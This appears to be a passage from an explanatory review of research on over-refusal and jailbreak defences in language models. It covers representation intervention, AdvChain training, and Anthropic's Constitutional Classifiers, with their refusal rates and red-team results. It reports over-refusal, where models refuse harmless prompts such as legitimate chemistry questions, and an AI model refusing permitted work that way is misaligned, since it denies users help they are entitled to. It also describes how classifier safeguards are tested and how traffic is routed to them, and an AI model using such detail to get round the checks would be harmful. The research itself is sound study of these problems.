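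Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* that defences against jailbreaks often cause severe over-refusal, where models refuse harmless prompts. They find that models fail to separate malicious prompts internally from harmless ones that resemble them. But adversarial training can also reduce over-refusal. *AdvChain* (2025) trains reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on examples that include recovery from needless hesitation. These models refused fewer harmless prompts than conventionally trained ones.

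### Separate classifiers

A developer can also leave the chat model unchanged and train a separate classifier to block harmful prompts and replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on those examples. A classifier that blocks everything is constant, and the standard classification loss penalises it on every harmless example. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted content essential for limiting over-refusal.

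Their system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The refusal rate on real user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. In the paper's best-known result, people spent over 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across the test questions, but they were testing an earlier prototype with a much higher refusal rate.

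*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a newer system refused 0.05% of traffic in a trial on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 2025 and January 2026. Testers found no jailbreak that answered all eight test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. To save computation, a lightweight first check sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

These refusal rates are far below those on *XSTest*, but they are measured on real requests, most of which are nowhere near the boundary between harmless and harmful. If one request in 1,000 were a legitimate chemistry question that resembled a dangerous one, a system could refuse half of these questions and still have an overall refusal rate of 0.05%.
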